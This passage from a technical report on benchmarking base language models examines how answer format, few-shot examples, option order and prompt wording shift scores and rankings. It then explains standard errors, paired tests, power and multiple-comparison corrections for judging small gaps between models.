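The better format also depends on the model. Gu and colleagues ran both formats on 15 base models with five solved examples in the prompt. Falcon-7B scored between 25% and 28% in letter format on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, which is about chance. In cloze format it scored 80.6% on ARC-Easy and 49.7% on ARC-Challenge, so the letter format understated its knowledge. The eight weakest models were all near chance on ARC-Challenge in letter format. Llama 3 8B did better in letter format, scoring 79.3% on ARC-Challenge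 compared with 57.1% in cloze format.

### When a model learns to answer by letter

Base models learn to answer by letter during pretraining, often suddenly. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7B model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU's validation questions. Its letter-format score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already well above chance. The letter score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off. The finished model scored 54.4% on the test questions in letter format and 42.4% in cloze format.

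Madaan, Singh and colleagues at Meta (2024) reported the same pattern in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7B models with Llama 2's architecture on 210 billion tokens each and tested them every 10 billion tokens. At the end of training, the models averaged 25.9% on MMLU in letter format and 37.5% in cloze format. The researchers also measured how steadily scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means every checkpoint beat the one before it and 0 means no trend. This measure was 0.95 for the cloze format and 0.09 for the letter format. When they trained a 13B model for longer, its letter score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its cloze score.

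The two jumps came at different points, but the models differed in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show what determines the timing. Size alone doesn't explain it. In Gu and colleagues' results, the finished versions of Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and the first OLMo-7B all scored 28% to 30% on MMLU in letter format, while the much smaller StableLM2-1.6B scored 40.4%. The amount of exam-like text in the training data is a plausible cause, but neither study varied it.

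A model that becomes able to use the letter format can appear to have learned far more than it has. The first OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-0424 are two versions of the same model, and the Allen Institute for AI announced the newer one as "A 24 point improvement on MMLU". Gu and colleagues report letter scores of 28.3% and 54.4% for the two, a gain of 26 points, but cloze scores of 40.5% and 42.4%, a gain of less than two. Much of the announced improvement probably came from the newer model's ability to use the letter format.

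For this reason, Madaan and colleagues advise researchers to use the cloze format when they compare pretraining choices. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025), which compares ways of filtering training text, also uses the cloze format, zero-shot, for English MMLU because that format is a more reliable indicator early in training.

Madaan and colleagues also argue that an early cloze score predicts the later letter score, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. But those models ranged from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, and a test that separates weak models from strong ones over so wide a range can still rank two similar models in the wrong order.

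### Gaps that depend on the format

The answer format can greatly change the gap between two models' scores, as it did for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the cloze format for ARC-Challenge, they scored 59.4% and 60.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. In Meta's model card for Llama 3, which used the letter format, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points. Both sources gave the models 25 solved examples, so either result could appear in a paper as "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Gu and colleagues got nearly the same gaps with their own prompts, 0.9 points in cloze format and 12 in letter format.

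It is hard to say which gap better describes the models. The cloze format compresses differences between strong models, since even Llama 3 70B scores only 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in that format, compared with 93.7% in letter format. Letter-format scores depend on skill with the format as well as knowledge. Llama 2 13B scores well above chance in letter format, so it can use the format, but it may still be worse at it than Llama 3 8B.

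The answer format can also reverse the order of two models. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 13B leads Llama 3 8B 83.9% to 81.8% in cloze format but trails it 62.4% to 63.8% in letter format. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B leads OLMo-7B-0424 by two points in cloze format but trails it by eight in letter format.

These models differ in training data and other respects besides architecture, but the same reversal occurs when the data and training settings are the same. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* compares an 8B Transformer, an 8B Mamba and an 8B Mamba2 that Nvidia trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. Mamba2 is the successor to Mamba, and neither has attention layers. The paper tests all three on MMLU in letter format, in cloze format, and in a mixed format in which the prompt lists the options but the harness scores their full text.

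| MMLU format | Solved examples | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0 | 38.3% | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Letter | 5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Options listed, text scored | 0 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| Options listed, text scored | 5 | 46.6% | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Cloze | 0 | 37.3% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Cloze | 5 | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.2% |

In letter format with five examples, the Transformer leads Mamba by 18 points. In cloze format, the two score the same with five examples, and Mamba leads by one point with none. A paper could use these models to argue that Mamba is far behind the Transformer or that it is just as good, depending on which format it used.

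The researchers conclude that the Mamba models contain the same knowledge as the Transformer but need more training to handle the format. They suggest that a model without attention has difficulty converting its knowledge of each option into a single letter. However, choosing a letter is probably not the only problem, because both Mamba models stay within six points of chance in the mixed format, where they don't have to name one. The difficulty seems to start as soon as the prompt lists the options.

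Results from longer training support the idea of a delay. The researchers trained a Transformer and a Mamba2 on 3.5 trillion tokens, and in letter format with no examples, Mamba2 scored 47.3% against the Transformer's 45.7%. The longer runs also used larger batches and higher learning rates, so the extra tokens may not be the only reason for this result. Each result comes from a single training run, so the one-point differences in the cloze rows are uninformative, but the 18-point gap is far too large to be run-to-run noise.

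The letter scores at 1.1 trillion tokens therefore show that the architectures differed in how soon their models learned to use a list of options. They are poor evidence of how much the models knew. The similar cloze scores are better evidence of this, though the compression described above may obscure a moderate difference.

### Taking the better of the two formats

Under Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard, evaluators run every model in both formats on each test and report the higher score. This allows the cloze format to be used for small models that cannot yet answer by letter, and the letter format for strong models whose cloze scores have levelled off. It also reduces the effect of a model's preference for one letter whatever the question, since that model's cloze score is likely to be higher and so be the one reported.

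The objection to the rule is that it can score two competing models on different tests. The table applies the rule to three pairs of models. The first two pairs use Gu and colleagues' scores, and the third uses the five-shot results from Nvidia's 1.1-trillion-token runs.

| Test and models | Letter format | Cloze format | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: StableLM2-1.6B / MPT-7B | 40.4% / 30.0% | 37.1% / 40.6% | 40.4% / 40.6% |
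| ARC-Easy: OLMo-7B-0424 / Llama 2 7B | 83.6% / 70.6% | 81.5% / 84.0% | 83.6% / 84.0% |
| MMLU: Transformer / Mamba | 46.3% / 28.0% | 39.2% / 39.3% | 46.3% / 39.3% |

The rule puts StableLM2-1.6B and MPT-7B only 0.2 points apart on MMLU because it compares StableLM2's letter score with MPT's cloze score. MPT leads by 3.5 points in cloze format and trails by 10.4 in letter format. The rule also gives a seven-point gap between the Transformer and Mamba, which appears in neither format.

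Taking the higher score also slightly inflates the result for a model that does about equally well in both formats, because the rule keeps whichever score came out higher by chance. It does not inflate the result for a model with one clearly better format.

The rule works well for its main purpose, ranking models of very different strength in one table. It also causes no trouble when both models do better in the same format. It is least suitable when one architecture has learned the letter format and the other has not, which is quite likely with models of a few billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens or fewer. Architecture papers can avoid the problem by reporting both formats for every model, as Gu and colleagues do in an appendix, because a gap that appears in both formats is much harder to attribute to the prompt.

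### What solved examples add

A few-shot prompt begins with solved questions in the same layout as the real one:

```
Question: What contains seeds?
 A. a human
 B. a pumpkin
 C. a soda can
 D. a leaf
Answer: B

Question: Which property of a mineral can you determine by sight?
 A. luster
 B. mass
 C. weight
 D. hardness
Answer:
```

A base model is not trained to follow instructions, so examples are the most direct way to show it what kind of text should come next. In letter format, they show that a single letter follows "Answer:", and in cloze format, that a short phrase follows rather than a full sentence or another question.

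The content of the worked examples seems to matter much less than their layout. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. In one test they replaced the usual examples with trivial questions that the models could certainly answer, and in another with questions from a different subject. Accuracy changed only slightly and the ranking hardly at all, so the examples were not supplying knowledge of the subject being tested.

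The same study suggests that models also pick up accidental patterns in the examples. When all five examples had the same correct letter, the reported accuracy of four models fell by 12 to 28 points. This drop is probably mostly an artefact, because the scores come from three MMLU subjects, while the baselines match typical scores on all 57. On the three hard subjects that the researchers used in another experiment, Mistral-7B scored 39% without any examples and between 35% and 43% with examples that all had the same correct letter. Varying the correct letters is still a sensible precaution, and Gu and colleagues chose OLMES's five examples by hand to do so.

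MMLU comes with its own examples, which are a separate set of questions that does not count towards the score (*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast*, 2024). Most evaluators use the same five examples for each subject, which removes one source of variation between published MMLU results.

Other benchmarks have no such standard. The old Open LLM Leaderboard used 25 examples for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande, all sampled from the benchmarks. HELM uses no examples for HellaSwag, and Meta's Llama 2 paper used none for ARC-Challenge. The next table combines these ARC-Challenge results with Gu and colleagues' five-shot scores. All of them use the cloze format and per-character scoring, but the prompts differ in smaller ways besides the number of examples.

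| Model | 0 examples (Llama 2 paper) | 5 examples (Gu and colleagues) | 25 examples (leaderboard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 42.6% | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 42.4% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9% | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% | 57.1% | 59.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five examples. Gu and colleagues stop at five for this reason and to save computation. The gain is larger for the stronger models. Five examples add 3.7 points for MPT-7B and 7.7 for Llama 2 13B, which widens the gap between them from 6.8 to 10.8 points. An architecture paper that compares its own model's zero-shot score with a baseline's 25-shot leaderboard score gives the baseline an advantage of five to ten points.

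The gain from worked examples also depends on the answer format. Lee and colleagues tested 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, drew them at random five times, and averaged the results. Examples helped more in the format that suited the test less, which narrowed the gap between the two formats, but that format usually still scored lower even with 10 examples. Five examples raised the MMLU score of Nvidia's Transformer by 8 points in letter format and 2 points in cloze format.

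Gu and colleagues found that prompts whose examples include written-out reasoning raise the MMLU scores of instruction-tuned models but tend to slightly lower those of base models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

### Whether solved examples favour Transformers

A longer prompt could disadvantage linear models because their memory has a fixed size. The best available evidence is Nvidia's study, which reports letter-format MMLU scores with and without five examples for models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

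| Model (8B) | 0 examples | 5 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45.69% | 50.07% | +4.38 |
| Hybrid (Mamba2 with four attention layers) | 51.46% | 53.60% | +2.14 |
| Mamba2 | 47.25% | 48.70% | +1.45 |

The gain from worked examples shrinks as Mamba2 layers replace attention layers. Mamba2 leads the Transformer by 1.6 points with no examples but trails it by 1.4 points with five. The researchers take this as a sign that Transformers are better at learning from the prompt.

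This evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one training run per architecture, at one size, on one test in one format. Nvidia's runs on 1.1 trillion tokens show the same pattern, but their Mamba models scored close to chance in letter format, so they had little ability for worked examples to improve. In cloze format, five examples added 2.0 points for the Transformer, 1.0 for Mamba and 0.5 for Mamba2, and these differences are small enough to be noise. None of these results cover gated linear attention or Gated DeltaNet.

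The mechanism is also unclear from the numbers. A linear model may gain less because it learns less from examples, or because the extra text makes it lose information it needs from the question. The second problem could matter even in fairly short prompts, since Nvidia's pure Mamba models began to misreport phone book entries once the phone book exceeded about 500 tokens.

A direct test would give each architecture 0, 1, 5 and 25 examples in both formats, and add a control that replaces the examples with unrelated text of the same length. If the linear model lost accuracy in the control, the prompt's length would be the problem. Until researchers run such a test, a linear model's zero-shot and five-shot scores are best read side by side. A lead that appears only zero-shot, or only with five examples, may come from how the models use the prompt.

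### The order and labels of the options

In letter format, a model may favour a particular position or letter. Alzahrani and colleagues measured this by moving the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question, using prompts without solved examples. The table shows results for four of their 11 models.

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
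| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% | 35.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 52.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| Yi-34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

Llama 2 7B has the lowest score of all 11 models on the original test and the highest when the correct answer is always A. Its bias towards A is so strong that the position of the answer matters more than its content. Llama 2 13B is biased towards C, so the bias can differ even between two sizes of the same model.

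Real benchmarks spread the correct answers across the letters, so a model gains little from preferring one letter. Gu and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "B" would score about 25%. A strong preference still hides knowledge, because the model gets questions wrong that it would have answered correctly with the options in another order.

Shuffling the options has a smaller effect than fixing the answer's position, but it can change rankings too. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options on three MMLU subjects, after rewording questions that had options such as "all of the above". Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while the chat version of Llama 2 13B gained 6 points. The three subjects have only a few hundred questions, so some of these changes are due to chance.

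Replacing the answer labels A, B, C and D with rare symbols lowered every model's accuracy and changed the ranking considerably. Yi-6B, third under the standard setup, dropped to seventh or eighth with rare symbols and with the cloze format. The researchers suspect that some models have adapted to the benchmark's usual layout, but they could not check this because the training data are not public. They recommend listing the options and scoring the full text of each, which reduced the models' bias toward particular answer positions. In Nvidia's tests, however, both Mamba models stayed near chance in that format.

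Another remedy is to ask each question four times, rotating the options so that every answer appears once under every letter, and to average the results. Gu and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much compute for a general standard. For a study of a few architectures it takes little compute, since four rotations need about as many model runs as scoring four options in cloze format.

### Small changes in wording

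Evidence on minor wording changes seems contradictory at first. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject name from MMLU's opening line and, in another test, ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". Neither change affected the ranking much. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found far greater sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.

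Sclar and colleagues wrote rules that generate prompt layouts with the same words but different capitalization, spacing, separators and option labels, so "Passage:" may become "PASSAGE" followed by a dash. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten layouts and measured the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy. The median difference was 7.5 points, and the difference for Llama 2 13B reached 76 points on one task. The differences persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning.

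The same study also measured how often a change of layout reverses a comparison. When one model beat another by at least two points in one layout, the chance that the other won by at least two points in a different layout was 14% for Llama 2 7B and Falcon-7B. It was also 14% for Llama 2 13B and 70B, even though the larger model has about five times as many parameters. A layout that suits one model may not suit another, so using the same prompt for both does not guarantee a fair comparison.

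The two studies measured different things. Sclar and colleagues measured the difference between the best and worst of ten layouts, which is much larger than the effect of a typical change, and most of their tasks were classification tasks rather than the benchmarks in architecture papers. Alzahrani and colleagues looked at the ranking of 11 models whose MMLU scores ranged from 42% to 73%. Across a range that wide, the ranking can stay the same even if every score moves by a point or two.

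Architecture papers deal with differences of a point or two. Gu and colleagues tested five models on four versions of the OLMES prompt: the standard one, one with different punctuation and wording before the answer, one with three of the five examples replaced, and one with both changes. They describe the scores as stable because the average over the four versions was within 1.4 points of the standard version. Even so, two models with similar scores changed places on ARC-Easy. Gemma 2 2B beat Llama 2 7B with the standard prompt (84.3% to 84.0%) and with new examples (83.9% to 83.4%), but lost with the changed wording (83.2% to 84.4%) and with both changes (82.8% to 84.4%).

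Parupudi (2026) found larger reversals in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, the largest recent test of such choices. Parupudi tested 12 instruction-tuned models zero-shot under 26 setups, using 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In 24 setups, which combined four prompt layouts with six option orders, the models wrote their answers. The other two used the cloze format. Four different models came first in at least one setup. Gemma 4 31B came first in all 12 setups that labelled the options with letters and gave no extra instruction, while Qwen3-14B came first in all six that labelled them with digits.

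Switching from written answers to cloze scoring changed the results most. On average, a model answered only 31% of the questions correctly under both methods, compared with 40% across the four prompt layouts and 60% across the six option orders. Mixtral 8x7B ranked eleventh of 12 under the reference setup but first under one of the cloze setups.

These results exaggerate the problem for base models. Parupudi tested chat-tuned models, and the cloze format is far from the conversations they were tuned for. Parupudi also did not separate wrong answers from answers that the software could not read, so part of the digit-label result may reflect how models write their answers. Architecture comparisons avoid unreadable answers because the harness reads probabilities directly. Labels and option order still affect the results, and this effect can be measured by running the two checkpoints through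 several reasonable prompts and reporting how the gap between them varies.

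## Error from the limited number of questions

Even with the prompt and the scoring rule fixed, a model's score depends on which questions are in the test. A different set of questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly higher or lower score. On the smaller benchmarks, this sampling error is larger than most gaps that architecture papers report. Comparing two models question by question reduces the error considerably, but often not enough to show whether a one-point gap is real.

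### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and an evaluator draws *n* of them at random. The score on one question is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. Its average is *p*, and its variance, which is the average squared distance from *p*, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent questions add up, so the number of correct answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and *p*:

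$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true value of *p* is unknown, so evaluators use the measured accuracy in its place. For a model that scores 50% on ARC-Challenge, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,172) = 0.0146, or 1.46 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives a range of 47.1% to 52.9%. If evaluators drew many sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain *p*. The table applies the formula to the six benchmarks at plausible accuracies for small base models.

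| Benchmark | Questions | Assumed accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 45% | 0.42 | ± 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 60% | 0.49 | ± 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 70% | 0.94 | ± 1.8 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 75% | 1.01 | ± 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 60% | 1.38 | ± 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 50% | 1.46 | ± 2.9 |

The standard error depends little on the assumed accuracy, since it is only about 8% smaller at 30% or 70% than at 50%. Increasing the number of questions has a larger effect, but halving the error requires four times as many questions.

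*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the number of questions with every score and the standard error in parentheses beneath it. The interval relies on averages of many scores following a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts this for benchmarks with thousands of questions but finds that it usually makes the error bars far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred. All six benchmarks are large enough for this method, but MMLU's 57 subjects average only about 250 questions each, so error bars for a single subject need more care.

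### The error of a gap between two models

Suppose models A and B each answered their own random set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two candidates who sat the same exam in different years. The one with the higher mark may simply have had the easier paper. Either score can be off, and the two errors can point in opposite directions, so the variances add:

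$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

If two models' scores have equal standard errors, the standard error of the gap between them is √2, or about 1.41, times as large. On ARC-Challenge it is about 2.1 points, so a gap would need to be about 4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that its 95% interval excludes zero.

This calculation is the best a reader can do with only two published scores. In most architecture papers, however, both models answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. An unusually easy or hard set of questions therefore raises or lowers both scores together, and the effect largely cancels out in the difference between them.

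### Counting the questions on which the models differ

A paired comparison uses the result for each question. In this example, two models have answered all 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 510 | 90 |
| **A wrong** | 70 | 502 |

Model A answered 600 questions correctly (51.2%) and model B answered 580 (49.5%), a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The 510 questions that both models got right and the 502 that both got wrong don't affect the gap, which comes entirely from the 160 questions that exactly one model got right.

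To get the standard error, give each question a difference of +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right, the average difference is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

With *a* = 90, *b* = 70 and *n* = 1,172, the square root is 12.6 and the standard error is 1.08 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 3.8 points. The interval includes both zero and a three-point lead for A, so the test establishes neither that A is better nor that the models are equally good.

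The unpaired formula gives an error of 2.1 points for the same two scores, so pairing cuts the error almost in half. Without pairing, that reduction would take three to four times as many questions.

The sign test (McNemar's test) leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each of the 160 questions would be like a coin toss, with A and B equally likely to be the one that got it right. The number of heads in 160 tosses is typically about 6 away from 80, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 occurs more than 10% of the time. To be significant, the split would have to be at least 93 to 67, a gap of 2.2 points.

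Another method is the bootstrap, in which software draws new sets of 1,172 questions from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the gap varies between the sets. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the sign test and the variance formula give practically the same result on large tests.

The counts in the example are realistic. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) obtained question-level results from the Open LLM Leaderboard for five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table compares two of them, the base models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The standard errors were calculated from Kotawala's counts and accuracies.

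| Benchmark | Only Gemma right | Only Llama right | Gemma's lead (points) | Paired error | Unpaired error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 100 | 78 | 1.88 | 1.14 | 2.02 |
| HellaSwag | 295 | 249 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| WinoGrande | 98 | 81 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.65 |

Gemma's leads on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande are not statistically significant. Its smaller lead on HellaSwag is borderline, with a p-value of 0.049 in one version of the test and 0.054 in another. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant. The models disagreed on only about 5% of HellaSwag's questions, compared with 15% on ARC-Challenge and 14% on WinoGrande.

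### How much pairing gains

The gain depends on how strongly the two models' question scores are correlated. Miller gives a formula that works from the two separate standard errors and the correlation *r*:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

When *r* = 0, this equals the unpaired error. Miller recommends that technical reports publish the score gap between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation, so that readers can judge a comparison without the question-level data.

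The paper's comparison of two models uses invented scores, but Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work for a wider audience, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests. If the two models' standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap by 16% at a correlation of 0.3 and by 45% at 0.7. Kotawala measured the gain from pairing in 40 comparisons on the three benchmarks above and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed for a given precision by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4.

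Wang calculates how large a gap between models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks. For models that solve about half the tasks, the threshold is about 11 points without pairing and about 8 points with it. Averaging each model's results over many attempts at every task lowers the threshold further, to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging cannot help when multiple-choice questions are scored by log-likelihood, because the model does not produce random answers.

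Wang's rule of thumb, derived from more than 100,000 model pairs, is that the paired error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The rule assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on each question, and it lets a reader estimate the error from published accuracies alone. For Gemma and Llama 3, it overestimates the error, giving 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge, where the paired error was 1.1, and 0.4 on HellaSwag, where it was 0.2. Much of Wang's data comes from models that generate answers by random sampling, which may add disagreements that log-likelihood scoring avoids.

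*Eval-Arena*, a public collection of head-to-head comparisons between thousands of model pairs, lists the smallest significant gap and the largest non-significant gap on each test. The table compares these with the gap that two separately tested models would need for significance at the accuracies assumed earlier.

| Benchmark | Gap needed in separate tests | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap |
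|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Part of the difference on HellaSwag arises because many of the models there probably score well above 60%, where the error is smaller. The last column is a good rough guide for reading an architecture paper. Real pairs of models can differ by one point on PIQA or two points on ARC-Challenge without the difference being significant.

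Pairing reduces the error only slightly when a model is mostly guessing, because its correct answers fall on random questions and are hardly correlated with the other model's. Wang found that on MMLU the error for models near chance was close to the unpaired value. Small linear models often score near chance on MMLU in letter format, as Nvidia's 8B Mamba models did.

### How many questions a one-point gap takes

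A test's power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there is one. Suppose A is truly better by δ, and the paired standard error is *S*. Measured gaps follow a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of them exceed δ − 0.84*S*. A gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96*S*, so for 80% power the true gap δ has to be about 1.96*S* + 0.84*S* = 2.8*S*.

If the models disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the gap is small, *S* is about √(*d*/*n*). Solving for *n* gives

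$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}$$

With 14% disagreement and a gap of one point, *n* is 7.84 × 0.14 / 0.01², or about 11,000 questions, more than nine times the size of ARC-Challenge. At the same rate of disagreement, the smallest true gap detectable with 80% power is about 3.1 points on ARC-Challenge, 2.9 on WinoGrande, 2.4 on PIQA and 2.1 on ARC-Easy.

HellaSwag can detect smaller gaps than its size suggests. With the 5% disagreement between Gemma and Llama 3, detecting a one-point gap takes only about 4,200 questions, and the test has 10,042. MMLU may be too small to detect a gap of that size. *Eval-Arena* lists a 0.8-point gap on MMLU that was not significant. With 14,042 questions, that is possible only if the two models disagreed on at least about a fifth of them. At that rate, detecting a one-point gap takes almost 16,000 questions.

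Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation contains a mistake, since the correlation of 0.5 that it assumes would give 727. It also scores models by probabilities rather than by ones and zeros. If answers are scored as one or zero and two models' scores differ on 14% of questions, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,200 questions. ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande are therefore about large enough to detect three-point gaps, but architecture papers use them to support claims of one-point gaps.

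Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. If A's true lead on ARC-Challenge is one point, the paired test finds a significant lead only about 15% of the time. A measured lead must be at least 2.1 points to be significant, so every significant lead is at least twice the true one. If researchers mainly publish results from the benchmarks or model versions on which their design won clearly, the published gaps will be too large on average.

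A gap can also be statistically significant on a test too small to detect such gaps reliably. Gemma's 0.46-point lead on HellaSwag had a p-value of 0.049, but Kotawala calculates that detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 20,255 questions, twice as many as the test has. Eleven of Kotawala's 40 comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect the gap they showed. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of up to two points and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. The 23 with larger gaps all had enough questions.

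Evaluators cannot easily add questions to an established benchmark, but they can get more information from each one. Miller suggests replacing the score of 1 or 0 with the probability that the model assigns to the correct letter. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of a question's score falls from 1/4 to 1/12, which reduces the error as much as tripling the number of questions. However, the new score does not measure accuracy. A model that assigns 40% to the correct letter and 20% to each of the other three scores 1 under the usual rule but 0.4 under Miller's, so a more confident model can score higher without getting more questions right. The new scores also cannot be compared with published accuracies.

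### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent questions. Reading tests break this assumption, because they ask several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage say less about the model than ten questions about ten passages. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group as a unit:

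$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_G^2}$$

Here *G* is the number of groups, and *D*₁ is the sum of the deviations in the first group, where a question's deviation is its score minus the overall average. The other groups' sums are defined the same way. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, their deviations mostly have the same sign and do not cancel, so the error is larger. For two models, the same formula applies to the difference between their scores on each question.

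Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was 1.88 times the ordinary error on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

None of the six benchmarks in this report is grouped by passage in this way, but some have other kinds of groups. WinoGrande's crowd workers wrote sentences in pairs with opposite correct answers. Where both sentences survived the filtering, a model that ignores the word that decides the answer gets one right and the other wrong. Such pairs can make the true error smaller than the ordinary formula gives.

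MMLU's questions fall into 57 subjects. Kotawala tested how such grouping affects comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 categories, using the nine pairs of adjacent models in the leaderboard's top ten. MMLU-Pro had too few questions to detect the gap between the models in four pairs when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and in six pairs when they were grouped by category. In the most extreme case, grouping raised the number of questions needed to detect a 6.6-point lead from 433 to 13,621, because the lead came mostly from a few categories.

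Whether subjects should count as groups depends on the claim. Nobody drew MMLU's 57 subjects at random, and a paper that claims a lead only on those subjects can treat them as fixed. But a lead that comes from a few subjects is weak evidence of better knowledge in general, which implies that the lead would carry over to other subjects. The choice of groups also changes how many pairs have too few questions. Five of the nine pairs had too few when Kotawala split each category in half, and all nine did when the groups were four levels of difficulty.

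### Many comparisons and the tools for them

A paper that compares a new architecture with three baselines on six benchmarks makes 18 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, each comparison would have a 5% chance of being significant, so the paper would contain about one false finding on average. A correction for multiple comparisons sets a stricter significance threshold for each. Holm's method, for example, compares the smallest of the 18 p-values with 0.05/18, the next smallest with 0.05/17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

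*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that does these calculations. The library reads the question-level output of lm-eval and HELM and returns the gap, its confidence interval and a p-value. Besides McNemar's test and the bootstrap, it offers a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' results on each question and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. For grouped questions, it resamples whole groups. It also applies Holm's correction to every pair of models, including pairs a paper does not discuss.

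Chandrahas applied the library to the MMLU scores of nine instruction-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 report, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. After correction for comparing all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Each would have been significant in an unpaired test without the correction.

The question-level results for these models are not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed them from the totals and had to use unpaired tests. The study therefore does not measure how much a paired test would help, though one would probably have separated more of the neighbouring models. Researchers who train their own models already have the question-level results, and publishing them with the paper would let any reader run the paired test.

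### Whether a fixed test set has sampling error

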